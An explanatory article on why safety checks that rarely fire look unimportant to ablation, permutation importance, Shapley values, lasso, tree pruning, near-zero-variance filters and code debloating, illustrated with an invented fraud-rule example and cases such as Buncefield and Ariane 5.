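# Why rarely triggered safety checks look dispensable under importance-based pruning

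## What rarely triggered safety checks are and how pruning judges them

A safety check, or detector, is any rule, alarm, model input, test or component meant to catch one kind of failure. Banks run rules that hold back suspicious payments. Fuel depots fit switches that stop a tank from overfilling, and compilers (programs that turn source code into something a machine can run) insert tests that halt a program before it reads the wrong part of memory. Some of these checks fire every hour, while others go years without firing because the failure they guard against almost never occurs.

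Systems accumulate checks as they age, and their operators remove some from time to time. A common method is to score each part by how much it contributes to the system's overall performance, then remove the parts with the lowest scores. This works well for most parts but badly for a check that fires only before a rare disaster, because such a check scores near zero on nearly every common measure, however severe the disaster would be.

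### An invented example

A hypothetical firm screens 1,000,000 payments a year with two rules. Rule A catches 2,000 small frauds a year, worth $500 each, and raises 4,000 false alarms. Rule B looks for one kind of large attack, which would cost the firm $8 million. It catches one every two years on average and raises 200 false alarms a year. Staff review every alert, at $50 per review. For simplicity, each attack is assumed to be a single payment, and Rule B is assumed to catch all of them.

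The base rate of a failure is how often it occurs among all cases, whether or not anything catches it. For the large attack, it is one payment in two million. Sensitivity is the share of failures that a check catches. It is 100% for B by assumption, and 80% for A if thieves attempt 2,500 small frauds a year. A failure that the check does not catch is a miss (a false negative), and a firing without a failure is a false alarm (a false positive). Precision is the share of a check's firings that are real failures. Severity is the loss from one uncaught failure. For the large attack it is $8 million, though choosing such a figure is hard. Expected loss is severity multiplied by how often the failure occurs, which is $4 million a year for the large attack.

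| Per year | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 2,000 | 0.5 |
| Share of all catches | 99.975% | 0.025% |
| False alarms | 4,000 | 200 |
| Precision | 33% | about 0.25% |
| Cost of reviewing alerts | $300,000 | about $10,000 |
| Expected loss prevented | $1 million | $4 million |

Anyone who ranks the two rules by catches or by precision will drop B. Accuracy, the share of all payments that the system classifies correctly, even improves when B goes: the firm sheds 200 false alarms a year and takes on half a miss, so accuracy rises by about 0.02 percentage points. Switching off A as well raises it again, from roughly 99.6% to 99.8%, because 4,000 false alarms disappear and only 2,000 misses replace them. (Frauds that neither rule catches count as errors in every version, so they are left out here.)

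Meteorologists faced the same problem in 1884. Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps had issued 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado", and 96.6% of them were correct. As Murphy recounts in *The Finley Affair* (1996), G. K. Gilbert pointed out two months later that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have scored 98.2%. Finley's forecasts had caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes, with 72 false alarms. That November the logician C. S. Peirce proposed a better score, the share of tornadoes caught minus the share of tornado-free cases that drew a false alarm. Finley scores 0.523, a forecaster who always says "no tornado" scores zero, and rule B would score very nearly 1. But the score ignores severity, so a tornado over an empty field counts as much as one over a town. Peirce also gave a formula for the average profit per prediction, which is closer to what the payments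 firm needs.

Precision misleads in a less obvious way. B wrongly flags about one payment in 5,000 and A about one in 250, so B is some twenty times more sparing with honest customers. Yet its precision is about 130 times lower. The formula, in the form that *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives it, explains why:

precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

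Here p is the base rate, TPR is the sensitivity, and FPR is the share of harmless cases that set off the check. When p is tiny, the false-alarm term dominates. To match A's 33%, B would have to cut its false alarms from 200 a year to one. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusions in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors of the time still raised a false alarm on about one harmless event in a hundred. A difference in precision between two checks therefore largely reflects how common the failures they look for are.

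The usual terms for rarity do not separate the two rules either. *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth, 2023) puts every event with a frequency of up to 1% into one class, "extremely rare", and lists card fraud there. Both of the firm's frauds belong in that class, though the small kind, at 2,500 attempts a year, is 5,000 times as common as the large one.

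### Importance scores, ablation and pruning

An importance score estimates how much one part contributes to the performance of the whole. One way to calculate it is through ablation, which means removing or disabling the part and measuring what changes. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) credits the computer scientist Allen Newell with bringing the term "ablation" into technical fields, and *Cross-Model Comparative Loss for Enhancing Neuronal Utility in Language Understanding* (2023) explains it as an analogy with brain surgery. Pruning is the permanent removal of the parts judged least important. It often uses the same experiment as ablation, but its purpose is to make the system smaller rather than to learn what each part does.

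It is a mistake to conclude that a part does nothing because removing it changed nothing measurable. Suppose the firm switches B off for a year as a trial. If attacks arrive at random, there is about a 61% chance that none comes that year. The firm would then see 200 fewer alerts, $10,000 saved and no losses. How long the trial would have to run to show a loss depends on the base rate of attacks.

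Published engineering advice also supports this kind of pruning. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) recommends that teams regularly leave out each input of a model in turn, to find and remove the unnecessary ones. SE-ML's *Actively Remove or Archive Features That are Not Used*, an entry in a catalogue of good practice, goes further and calls features that are only rarely present "good candidates for removal". Google's *Rules of Machine Learning* also tells engineers to consider how much of the data a feature covers, but it makes an exception for rare, precise signals, such as a feature that appears in only 1% of the data if 90% of the examples that have it are positive. B fires on 0.02% of payments and is right about one time in 400, so it is too rare and too imprecise to qualify. The advice probably does little harm in Google's own examples,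 which are mostly about ranking apps and search results, where one bad result is about as harmful as another.

### Why people prune at all

There are good reasons to remove parts of a system, and a defence of rare checks should address them. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, name three aims for reducing a model's inputs: better predictions, faster and cheaper ones, and a clearer view of the process behind the data. Removing inputs can improve predictions because a model with many inputs can overfit, which means it fits accidents in the data it learned from and then does worse on new cases. *A review of feature selection techniques in bioinformatics* (2024) lists avoiding overfitting among the most important objectives of selection. Rare checks are more exposed to this problem than most, because a rule written after a single attack may describe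 only that attack.

Keeping everything is not a safe default, because it carries risks beyond the $50 cost of each alert. Even an input that adds almost nothing can break the model when somebody changes its source. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a model that still relies on old product numbers and breaks a year later, when a colleague deletes the code that fills them in. They also cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

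In *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (2026), Ebrahimzadeh and Shaikhha found that safety checks slowed a matrix multiplication written in the programming language Julia by a factor of 4.15.

False alarms take up people's time and wear down their trust until they begin to ignore real alarms too, which practitioners call alarm fatigue. This is perhaps the most serious argument for removing a noisy check, because it concerns safety itself. At the invented firm, though, B accounts for only about 3% of all alerts, so a manager who wanted to reduce the reviewers' load would have to start with A.

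### Three reasons for silence

A safety check may have no recorded firings because the failure is rare, because the check is broken, or because the failure can no longer happen. The log looks the same in all three cases, but the lack of firings justifies removing the check without a replacement only in the third. The drawbacks of a check on a rare failure may still outweigh the harm it prevents, which would also justify removing it, but someone has to work out whether they do.

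Rule B has a real counterpart in a case of rare failure. In February 2016 hackers broke into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank and sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 payment orders, worth nearly $1 billion. According to Fortune (2016), the New York Fed blocked 30 of them; four payments totalling $81 million went through, and another $20 million came back because the hackers had misspelled the recipient's name. Luck helped to save the rest. BusinessLIVE's *How New York Fed fumbled over the Bangladesh Bank cyber heist* (2016) traces it to the word "Jupiter" in the address of a Philippine bank. US sanctions on Iran also covered a tanker and a shipping firm with that name. The Fed held the 30 orders for sanctions review and only afterwards judged them potentially fraudulent, the Australian broadcaster SBS reported. The sanctions screen existed to catch payments to sanctioned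 parties. Judged strictly by that purpose, the match on a word in the bank's address was a false alarm and would have lowered the screen's precision.

A broken check is more dangerous than a missing one, because people go on relying on it. At the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, a petrol tank had a gauge with alarms and an independent switch that would shut off the flow if the petrol rose too high. Contractors fitted the switch in July 2004. It needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the disaster, found that the contractors seem to have taken the padlock for an anti-tamper device and left it off. Without it, the lever could stay in or drop into a position that disabled the switch after a routine test. On 11 December 2005 the gauge stuck, the switch did not shut off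 the flow, and more than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped before the vapour exploded, injuring over 40 people. Nobody had decided to do without the switch, but until the tank overfilled, a disabled switch behaved the same way as a working one.

A check that never triggers may be broken or may have had nothing to catch, and waiting does not show which. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explains in *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* that the chance of a safety system failing when needed grows over time, until a test reveals the hidden fault and somebody repairs it. For systems that seldom have to act, HSE's aim is to find dangerous faults by testing before a real emergency exposes them. A test can also miss a fault. After Buncefield, HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* warned that a switch of this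 type could appear to work normally when tested and still be inoperative in normal use. The payments firm could proof-test B by sending a fake attack through it. Similarly, OpenAI explains in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that such conversations are too uncommon for it to rely on measurements of real use alone, so it also tests its models on deliberately difficult cases.

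That leaves failures that can no longer happen, and compilers offer the cleanest examples. One Swift program that Ebrahimzadeh and Shaikhha examined steps a counter from 16 to 63 and looks up the element 16 places back in a list of 64. The position never exceeds 47, so the check that it lies inside the list can never fire. The ordinary compiler keeps the check because it works out the counter's range and the list's length in separate analyses and never combines them. Their tool, ODeSSy, passes both facts to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. ODeSSy deletes the check only if the solver proves that no run of the program can trigger it. If the solver reaches no answer, the check stays. Removing such dead checks made the Julia matrix multiplication up to 3.78 times faster. Until now, programmers who wanted that speed have had to switch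 off all checks and lose the protection. Where checks are dead only for well-formed inputs, ODeSSy replaces them with one quick test in front of the loop and runs the check-free version only when the input passes.

Outside compilers, people who leave out a safety check rarely have proof that it is unnecessary. They rely on assumptions about operating conditions, which can change. The guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket contained seven variables that could cause an error when the computer converted them to whole numbers. To keep the computer's workload under 80%, the engineers protected four and left the other three unprotected, reasoning that they were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. For the variable related to horizontal velocity, that was true of Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 reused the software, and its horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast. On its first flight,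 in June 1996, the unprotected conversion failed and shut down both guidance units within a fraction of a second of each other. The rocket broke up about 39 seconds into the flight sequence.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) also gives a reason to remove unneeded code. The code that failed belonged to a realignment function that served no purpose on Ariane 5, and the engineers had kept it only so that the rocket would share its software with Ariane 4. Either protecting the variable or deleting the function would have prevented this failure. The Board's first recommendation was to switch the function off immediately after lift-off and, more generally, to run no software in flight unless it is needed.

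## Importance scores and feature selection penalise rare signals

We can describe the problem most exactly in statistical models, where a known formula gives the importance of each input, or feature. Many features record the answer to a yes/no question, such as whether a patient has a certain diagnosis or whether Rule B fired on a payment. Let q be the share of cases in which the answer is yes. Rule A fires on 6,000 payments in a million, so its q is 0.006. Rule B's q is about 0.0002.

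Most of the usual importance scores and feature selection methods depend on rarity through q(1−q), the variance of a yes/no feature that is present in a fraction q of cases. Variance measures how much the feature differs from case to case. It peaks at 0.25 when q = 0.5. For a feature present in one case out of a thousand (q = 0.001), it is 0.000999, about 250 times smaller.

### Four common importance scores

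Permutation importance measures how much a trained model's error grows when an analyst shuffles one feature's values among the test cases. Shuffling a rare feature changes very few cases. If a yes/no feature is yes in a fraction q of cases, a case switches from yes to no with probability q(1−q), and from no to yes with the same probability. The shuffle therefore changes about 2q(1−q) of the cases, which is half of them at q = 0.5 but only 0.2% at q = 0.001. Among 10,000 test cases at the lower rate, about ten lose a real signal, about ten gain a false one, and the rest stay the same. Even if the model got all twenty right before the shuffle and wrong after it, its error rate would rise by just 0.2 percentage points.

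Drop-column importance is ablation followed by retraining: the analyst trains a new model without the feature and compares its errors with those of the original. This costs a full training run for every feature, and rare features fare no better. At worst, the new model can treat every case as though the feature were absent, which alters its predictions only where the feature was present. Accuracy therefore need not fall by more than q, or 0.1 percentage points in the example. Chance differences between two training runs can easily be that large. (A feature also scores near zero if another one can take over its work, which is a different problem.)

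Decision trees, which sort cases by asking one question after another, have a score of their own. At each point the training procedure picks the question that best separates positive from negative cases, and a feature's split gain is the total separation that questions about it achieve. *A random forest approach to the detection of epistatic interactions* gives the formula. The impurity of a group is the share of negative cases multiplied by the share of positive ones. The gain from a split is the impurity of the group minus the average impurity of the two subgroups, with the subgroups' sizes as weights. For a yes/no feature this simplifies to

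gain = q(1−q)(a − b)²

where a is the share of positives among cases with the feature and b is the share among cases without it. Suppose half of all cases are positive, and a feature with q = 0.001 turns that even chance into certainty. Its gain is no larger than that of a feature with q = 0.5 that moves the chance by about three percentage points. The rare feature does come out on top if the outcome is as rare as the feature itself, because a perfect detector of the only kind of failure in the data removes all the impurity there is. It loses when the data mix its failure with commoner ones.

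Geneticists face this problem with rare gene variants. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) describes impurity-based scores as biased towards variants with a high minor allele frequency, meaning that the less common version of the gene is still fairly widespread. The paper offers a correction that is almost as fast to compute as the original score. This correction should stop common variants from ranking high just because they are common, but a rare variant with a real effect still separates only a few people from the rest.

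The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. A player's Shapley value is the amount they add to the winnings when they join the team, averaged over every possible order in which the players could join. In a model, the features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction for one case and the average prediction. Until a feature joins, the calculation averages the prediction over the values that feature takes in the data.

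A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient, β, and adds up the results. If the features are also independent of one another, the order of arrival makes no difference. The Shapley value of a yes/no feature is then β(1−q) in a case that has the feature and −βq in a case that lacks it. To get one score per feature, analysts usually ignore the signs and average over all cases:

q × |β|(1−q) + (1−q) × |β|q = 2|β|q(1−q)

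By default, a popular chart in the software library SHAP ranks features by this average and shows only the top ten. SHAP's developers note in *beeswarm plot* that this order places less emphasis on "rare but high magnitude impacts". They suggest sorting by the largest absolute value instead, although a single odd case can then put a feature at the top.

The table compares a common and a rare feature that have the same coefficient, β = 1, in a linear model with independent features.

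| Score | Formula | q = 0.5 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance (rise in squared error) | 2q(1−q) | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Drop-column importance (rise in squared error) | q(1−q) | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Split gain (with a − b = 1) | q(1−q) | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Mean absolute Shapley value, all cases | 2q(1−q) | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Mean absolute Shapley value, only cases with the feature | 1−q | 0.5 | 0.999 |

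Suppose a linear model at the payments firm predicts fraud from the two rules alone. An alert from A raises the predicted chance of fraud by about 33 percentage points, and an alert from B raises it by about a quarter of a point. The mean absolute Shapley value of A is then about 4,000 times that of B. This matches the ratio of their catches because, for a rare check, |β| × q is roughly the share of all payments in which the check catches a fraud. An analyst who uses Shapley values to get a more refined view of the two rules therefore gets the same ranking as from counting catches. Split gain squares the difference between a and b, so the gain for A is more than 500,000 times the gain for B.

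The result also depends on what the model predicts. If it predicted dollars lost, an alert from B would raise the prediction by about $20,000 and one from A by $167. B's importance score would then be about $8 and A's about $2. But the model could learn this only from data that contained an attack.

### Scoring only the cases where the feature is present

Averaging only over the cases that have the feature reverses the order of the two features. Over those cases, the mean absolute Shapley value is |β|(1−q), which is almost the whole coefficient for the rare feature and half of it for the common one. The common feature scores lower because the average prediction already includes half of its effect. An analyst can do the same with ablation by switching the feature off in the cases that have it and measuring how much worse the model does on only those cases.

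This kind of score shows how much a feature matters when it matters at all, which is what most people want to know about a safety check. But with q = 0.001, a test set of 10,000 cases contains only about ten relevant ones, so one or two unusual cases can change the result. The score also leaves out frequency, so a feature that helps one case in a million can tie with one that helps half of them. Reporting both the frequency and the effect where present takes little extra work and keeps a rare strong feature from looking like a common weak one.

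### When the outcome is rare too

Safety checks usually combine a rare feature with a rare outcome, and the rarity of the outcome also distorts permutation importance. Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix (2013), in *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests*, studied this effect in random forests, models in which many decision trees vote. The standard score measures how much shuffling a feature increases each tree's error rate on cases the tree did not train on, and averages this increase over all trees.

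If only 5% of cases are positive, a forest may classify every case as negative. Shuffling a useful feature then causes few errors among the negatives, because a tree predicts positive only for a very specific pattern of values, which a random shuffle rarely produces. Among the positives, shuffling can destroy that pattern and make a correct prediction wrong. But the tree already misclassified most of the positives, and they make up only 5% of the cases counted in the error rate.

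Janitza and her co-authors replaced the error rate with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The AUC weights both classes equally, however small one of them is. They simulated data with 15 useful features of varying strength and 50 useless ones, and varied the rarer class from 50% to 1% of cases. When the rarer class made up only five of 500 cases, the standard importance score no longer separated useful features from useless ones. The AUC-based score still did, though less well than in balanced data.

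Real data on RNA editing in plants gave a similar result. The researchers took 43 genuine features, added a shuffled copy of each, and removed cases from one class to create the imbalance. The AUC-based score was better at ranking the genuine features above the copies, and its advantage was greatest when the rarer class made up between 5% and 15% of cases. Both scores detected strong features fairly reliably. Even in the simulations with only 100 cases, they detected nearly all of them until the rarer class fell below 20%.

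The choice of measure can greatly affect how important a safety check looks. Suppose one case in 1,000 is a failure, and a feature is present in half of the failures and in no other cases. If a model uses only this feature, shuffling its values raises the error rate by 0.1 percentage points but lowers the AUC from 0.75 to about 0.5.

However, the AUC-based score balances the two classes, not the kinds of failure within a class. If the payments firm labels both kinds of fraud "fraud", large attacks make up one fraud in 5,000, and missing all of them would lower the AUC by at most 0.0002. To protect B, the firm would have to label large attacks separately and score the features for that label on its own. Janitza and colleagues also point out that their method does not change how the trees are trained, so a forest that has learned to ignore the rarer class will still tend to ignore it.

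### Filters that act before any model exists

An importance score does harm only when somebody deletes features because of it. Many teams start deleting features before they compute importance scores, using a filter that removes those that hardly vary. The R package caret, a widely used toolkit for training models, has such a filter. According to caret's *Identification of near zero variance predictors*, the function flags a feature if its most common value is more than 19 times as frequent as the second most common and its number of distinct values is less than 10% of the number of cases.

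For a yes/no feature, the first condition holds when (1−q)/q exceeds 19, which happens whenever q is below 5%. The second condition holds in any data set with more than 20 cases. By default, the function therefore flags every yes/no feature that is present in fewer than one case in 20. The documentation's example is a feature with 999 identical values among 1,000 cases, so q = 0.001. The function would flag both of the firm's rules for removal, including Rule A, which makes 2,000 catches a year. The calculation does not use the outcome, so it treats a perfect predictor the same as a useless one with the same q.

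The package's guide, *Pre-Processing*, gives two reasons for such a filter. A few unusual cases may have too much influence on the model, and a rare feature may become constant when the analyst splits the data for testing, which makes some models crash. In the guide's main example, on drug resistance, the filter reduces the number of features describing 528 compounds from 342 to 297. Several of the removed features differ from their usual value in only one compound.

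That is hard to object to, because no standard test could show that such a feature is useful. In cross-validation, the analyst repeatedly trains a model on most of the data and tests it on the rest. If only one compound has the feature, that compound is either in the training data, so the test never involves the feature, or in the test data, so the model can't learn from it.

In another example from the guide, the same filter removes a much more common signal. The data describe 4,331 computing jobs, and one feature is the number of other jobs waiting at the time. The filter deletes this feature even though it is above zero for 24% of the jobs, probably because the non-zero values are spread over many different numbers, so none is nearly as common as zero.

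### How the lasso shrinks rare features to zero

The lasso is a form of regression that selects features as it fits the model. It adds a penalty of λ for every unit of coefficient size, so a feature keeps a non-zero coefficient only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty it adds. Because coefficients depend on units of measurement, analysts usually rescale the features first. In *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, Larsson and Wallin (2025) found almost no earlier research on how the choice of rescaling method affects the result. The choice matters a great deal for yes/no features.

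They start with an idealised case, in which the data contain no noise and the features are orthogonal, meaning uncorrelated once centred. If β is the true coefficient, n is the number of cases and s is the number by which the analyst divides the feature, the lasso's estimate is

estimate = S(βnq(1−q)/s) × s / (nq(1−q))

Here S stands for soft thresholding, which moves a number towards zero by λ and sets it to exactly zero if its size is λ or less. The feature therefore survives only if

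|β| > λs / (nq(1−q))

The rest depends on the divisor, s. Standardisation, the usual choice in statistics, divides each feature by its standard deviation, √(q(1−q)). Another common method divides each feature by its largest value, which is one for a yes/no feature, so the feature doesn't change. Variance scaling divides by q(1−q).

| Scaling | s | Smallest coefficient that survives | Hurdle at q = 0.001 compared with q = 0.5 |
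|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | λ / (nq(1−q)) | about 250 times as high |
| Standardisation | √(q(1−q)) | λ / (n√(q(1−q))) | about 16 times as high |
| Variance scaling | q(1−q) | λ / n | the same |

Suppose the analyst sets the penalty so that the lasso just keeps a feature that is present in half the cases and changes the chance of failure by ten percentage points (β = 0.1). A feature with q = 0.001 would then need a coefficient of 1.6 with standardisation and 25 without it. No feature can change a probability by more than 1, so the lasso would delete even a perfect detector that fires this rarely, with or without standardisation.

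Larsson and Wallin acknowledge that real features are almost never orthogonal, so they also simulated noisy data with 500 cases and 1,000 features. Twenty features had a true coefficient of 1, ranging from evenly balanced to 99% one value. Without scaling, the estimate for the most unbalanced one was consistently zero. Correlation between the features made no difference to this bias. In four public data sets, the choice of scaling also changed which features the lasso selected. In one, on chemical compounds called triazines, the five features with the largest coefficients under standardisation all got a coefficient of zero when the researchers instead divided each feature by its largest value.

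The factor of 16 has some justification. The standard error of an estimated coefficient is proportional to 1/√(nq(1−q)), so it is also about 16 times as large at q = 0.001 as at q = 0.5. Standardisation thus holds a rare feature to roughly the same standard of evidence as a common one, and the rare feature is harder to select because there is less evidence about it. The factor of 250 lacks this justification and comes from leaving the feature in units of zero and one, often to speed up computation.

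Variance scaling removes the gap but makes the estimates much noisier. According to the formulas for noisy data, as a feature becomes extremely rare, its chance of selection approaches 100% under variance scaling and zero without scaling, whether or not it has any effect. Under standardisation, the chance approaches a value that depends on the penalty and the noise but not on the true coefficient, so a very rare feature with a strong effect is no more likely to be selected than one with no effect. With too few cases, none of the three scalings can separate real signals from accidents. Which one predicts best depends on how noisy the data are, and the two researchers suggest tuning the degree of scaling. However, if the analyst tunes it by average error over all cases, a rare feature again has little influence on the result.

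### Pruning a decision tree

A decision tree can keep growing until it has a branch for every oddity in its training data, so analysts cut it back. The standard method, cost-complexity pruning, repeatedly removes the branch with the smallest "effective alpha", as scikit-learn's *Post pruning decision trees with cost complexity pruning* describes. Effective alpha is the rise in the tree's total impurity when a branch is removed, divided by the reduction in the number of end points. Total impurity weights each group by its share of the cases, so rarity again lowers a branch's score.

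A branch might handle only one case in 1,000, with failures and harmless events equally common among those cases, and separate the two perfectly with a single split. Its effective alpha would be 0.25 × 0.001, or 0.00025. Another branch might apply one split to every case and lower the impurity only from 0.25 to 0.2495. Its effective alpha would be 0.0005, twice as high, so pruning would remove the perfect branch first unless the analyst had given failures extra weight in training.

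The analyst still has to decide where to stop pruning, commonly by choosing the tree that scores best on a separate validation set. In a validation set of 1,000 cases, about one would reach the rare branch, so removing the branch would change the score by one case at most, and quite possibly not at all. When two trees score the same, many analysts choose the smaller one.

### Combining related rare features

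Collecting more data helps only if it brings more cases that have the feature. Yan and Bien (2018), in *Rare Feature Selection in High Dimensions*, proved a version of this for ordinary regression without any penalty. If a feature is present in k cases, and k stays fixed while the data set grows without limit, the estimate of its coefficient never settles on the true value. The probability of an error larger than η is at least 2Φ(−η√k/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This bound does not depend on the size of the data set. With k = 4, there is at least a 32% chance that the estimate is wrong by more than half of σ.

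Their remedy is to combine rare features that have similar meanings. They tested it on more than 200,000 TripAdvisor hotel reviews, predicting each reviewer's rating from the adjectives in the text. Over 95% of the 7,787 adjectives appeared in fewer than 5% of the reviews. Text analysts routinely discard such words, even though a rare word like "ghastly" strongly suggests a low rating. The lasso could not pick out highly predictive words when they were too rare. Adding up the counts of "horrid", "hideous", "awful" and similar words produces a feature common enough for the model to estimate its effect. This loses little useful information, since the difference between "horrid" and "hideous" probably doesn't matter for predicting the rating.

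Yan and Bien group words using a tree that places words of similar meaning on neighbouring branches. They build the tree from a separate body of text, so it does not depend on the ratings. Every branching point gets a number, and a word's coefficient is the sum of the numbers on the path from the root to that word. A penalty pushes these numbers towards zero. Where all the numbers below a branching point are zero, the words under it share one coefficient, which is the same as adding up their counts. The data thus determine how coarse each group is.

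A second theorem shows how much grouping can achieve under ideal conditions. It assumes that every feature occurs in exactly one case and that the features fall into groups, each with a single shared coefficient, which is zero for one group. For coefficients within a certain range of sizes, the lasso on the separate features identifies the correct signs with a probability of at most 1/e, about 37%, in very large data sets, whatever the penalty. Given the correct groups, the probability approaches 100%. In practice nobody has the correct groups, and the benefit depends on how good the tree is.

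The American version of the International Classification of Diseases arranges over 69,000 diagnosis codes in a tree, and most of them are rare in any one hospital's data. In *Tree-Guided Rare Feature Selection and Logic Aggregation with Electronic Health Records Data*, Chen, Aseltine and colleagues (2024) criticise the common practice of deleting codes below some frequency, because the cut-off can be arbitrary and the deleted codes may carry information. Shortening every code to its first few digits is also common, but it discards detail even where it matters.

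Chen and colleagues' method merges codes only where the data support it, and it joins them with "or" instead of adding them up. For example, a patient with any of the six kinds of adjustment disorder could count as having adjustment disorder, and having two would not count double. In a study of suicide risk, they report that this made the predictions better and easier to interpret.

The earlier lasso formula gives an estimate of the gain from combining rare features. Ten features with q = 0.001 that never occur together can be combined into one feature with q = 0.01. Under standardisation, the combined feature's hurdle is about five times that of a balanced feature, compared with about 16 times for each original feature.

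Merging works only if the members of a group have similar effects. If the payments firm combined B with A in a single "suspicious payment" feature, that feature would mostly reflect A's 6,000 alerts rather than B's 200. It would be better to merge B with another rule against large attacks, if the firm had one. Some checks guard against a failure unlike any other, so there is no suitable check to merge them with.

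### The case for filtering

Feature selection sometimes favours rare features, and the results can be worse. Lim, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning Approaches for Type 2 Diabetes Prediction and Care Management*, built models from the records of 755,000 patients to predict who would develop diabetes or its complications. An automatic procedure chose the features for each model, and some choices made little clinical sense, such as using disorders of the jaw to predict uncontrolled diabetes. Most of the surprising features were yes/no features present in fewer than 1% of patients.

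The team had three worries about these features. Clinicians would want to know why a jaw disorder mattered, and nobody could easily explain it. Each feature was relevant to very few patients, and the models might have overfitted to one set of records.

A procedure that searches many rare features and rewards strong associations, regardless of how many cases support them, is likely to overfit. If 30% of a population develops a disease, the chance that all five patients with an unrelated feature develop it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Among 828 such features, each present in five patients, about two would therefore look like perfect predictors.

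The researchers then removed every yes/no feature that was present in fewer than 2% or more than 98% of patients and ran the selection again. This eliminated between 67% and 71% of the candidates, depending on the task. For the step from pre-diabetes to diabetes, it eliminated 828 of 1,174. The cross-validation scores did not fall on any of the six tasks, and they improved for nerve damage (from 0.58 to 0.74), kidney disease and eye disease.

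An unchanged average is weak evidence that the deleted features were useless. The improvements are stronger evidence, because they suggest that the rare features had been making results worse, probably by taking the places of better ones.

A filter like this makes most sense for features found by a large automatic search, where a small number of cases is the only reason to believe in them. It makes less sense for a feature that somebody added because they understood how a failure happens, since a frequency cut-off ignores that knowledge, which is also evidence. Protein in the urine, a recognised early sign of diabetic kidney damage, may be an example from the study. It was in the first list for kidney disease but is missing from the second, which adds measurements of albumin and potassium. Lim and colleagues left it to later work to check whether the new lists make clinical sense.

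## Removing program code and network weights that tests never exercise

Large programs contain many checks that run only when something goes wrong. Engineers can shrink a program by removing code its users do not need, which they call debloating. Many debloating tools decide what is needed by running the program on sample inputs and deleting whatever did not run. If no sample input triggers the check for a rare failure, that check gets an importance score of zero, whereas a statistical model might have given it a low but nonzero score.

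### From sample runs to a smaller program

*RAZOR* (Qian, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool of this kind that works on finished programs. The user supplies inputs that represent their intended use. RAZOR runs the program on these inputs and records which instructions execute and which way the program goes at each branch. It then writes a new program from the recorded instructions. Where a branch led to code that is now missing, RAZOR inserts a fault handler that stops the program.

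Two other tools, CHISEL and Blade, work by ablation. They delete a piece of source code, rerun the tests, and keep the deletion if the tests still pass.

Qian and colleagues describe an image viewer that asks the operating system for memory, checks whether the address is a multiple of 16, and rounds it up if it is not. If every address in the sample runs is already a multiple of 16, the rounding line never executes. A tool that deletes unexecuted lines will remove that line, and the program may then crash the first time it receives an address that is not a multiple of 16.

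Much of the benefit of debloating is better security. Someone who opens only PNG images is safer if their image viewer has no JPEG reader, because an attacker can no longer exploit a bug in it by sending a malformed JPEG. According to Qian and colleagues, many serious vulnerabilities are in features that most people never use. They suggest that a bank could give its customers a browser that supports only the functions its website needs.

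### What the trimmed programs lose

New tests may fail to show that a trimmed program is broken, because they can have the same blind spots as the tests that guided the trimming. In *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026) therefore trimmed 11 programs by hand. They chose one use for each program and kept the code that this use requires, including its error handling. For mkdir, a Unix program that creates directories, this cut the code from 5,673 lines to 2,967. Two of the researchers trimmed every program independently, and their agreement averaged about 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

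The team then compared the hand-trimmed programs with the output of seven tools. They could assess an eighth, RAZOR, only by inspection, because its output does not map reliably onto the source code. Three of the seven use static analysis, which examines the code without running it to determine which parts could run under the chosen options.

| Tool | Guided by | Needed code deleted, average | Needed code deleted, worst program | Unneeded code kept, average |
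|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blade | Test runs | 71% | 94% | 9% |
| CHISEL | Test runs | 73% | 86% | 10% |
| Cov | Test runs | 55% | 72% | 24% |
| CovA | Test runs and static analysis | 29% | 45% | 57% |
| LMCAS | Static analysis | 5% | 48% | 85% |
| TRIMMER | Static analysis | 6% | 37% | 66% |
| OCCAM | Static analysis | 0% | 0% | 80% |

The figures for the first four tools are shares of lines, and those for the last three are shares of functions. A tool can keep a function and still delete lines inside it, so the two groups are not strictly comparable. The averages leave out programs that a tool failed to process.

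The 94% comes from sed, a text-editing program, and most of that loss probably has little to do with safety. The team kept 92% of sed's lines because they ran it with a script file, which can use any sed feature, but the tests used only some of those features. The share of error handling in the other losses is also unknown, but tools guided by test runs repeatedly deleted it, among other things.

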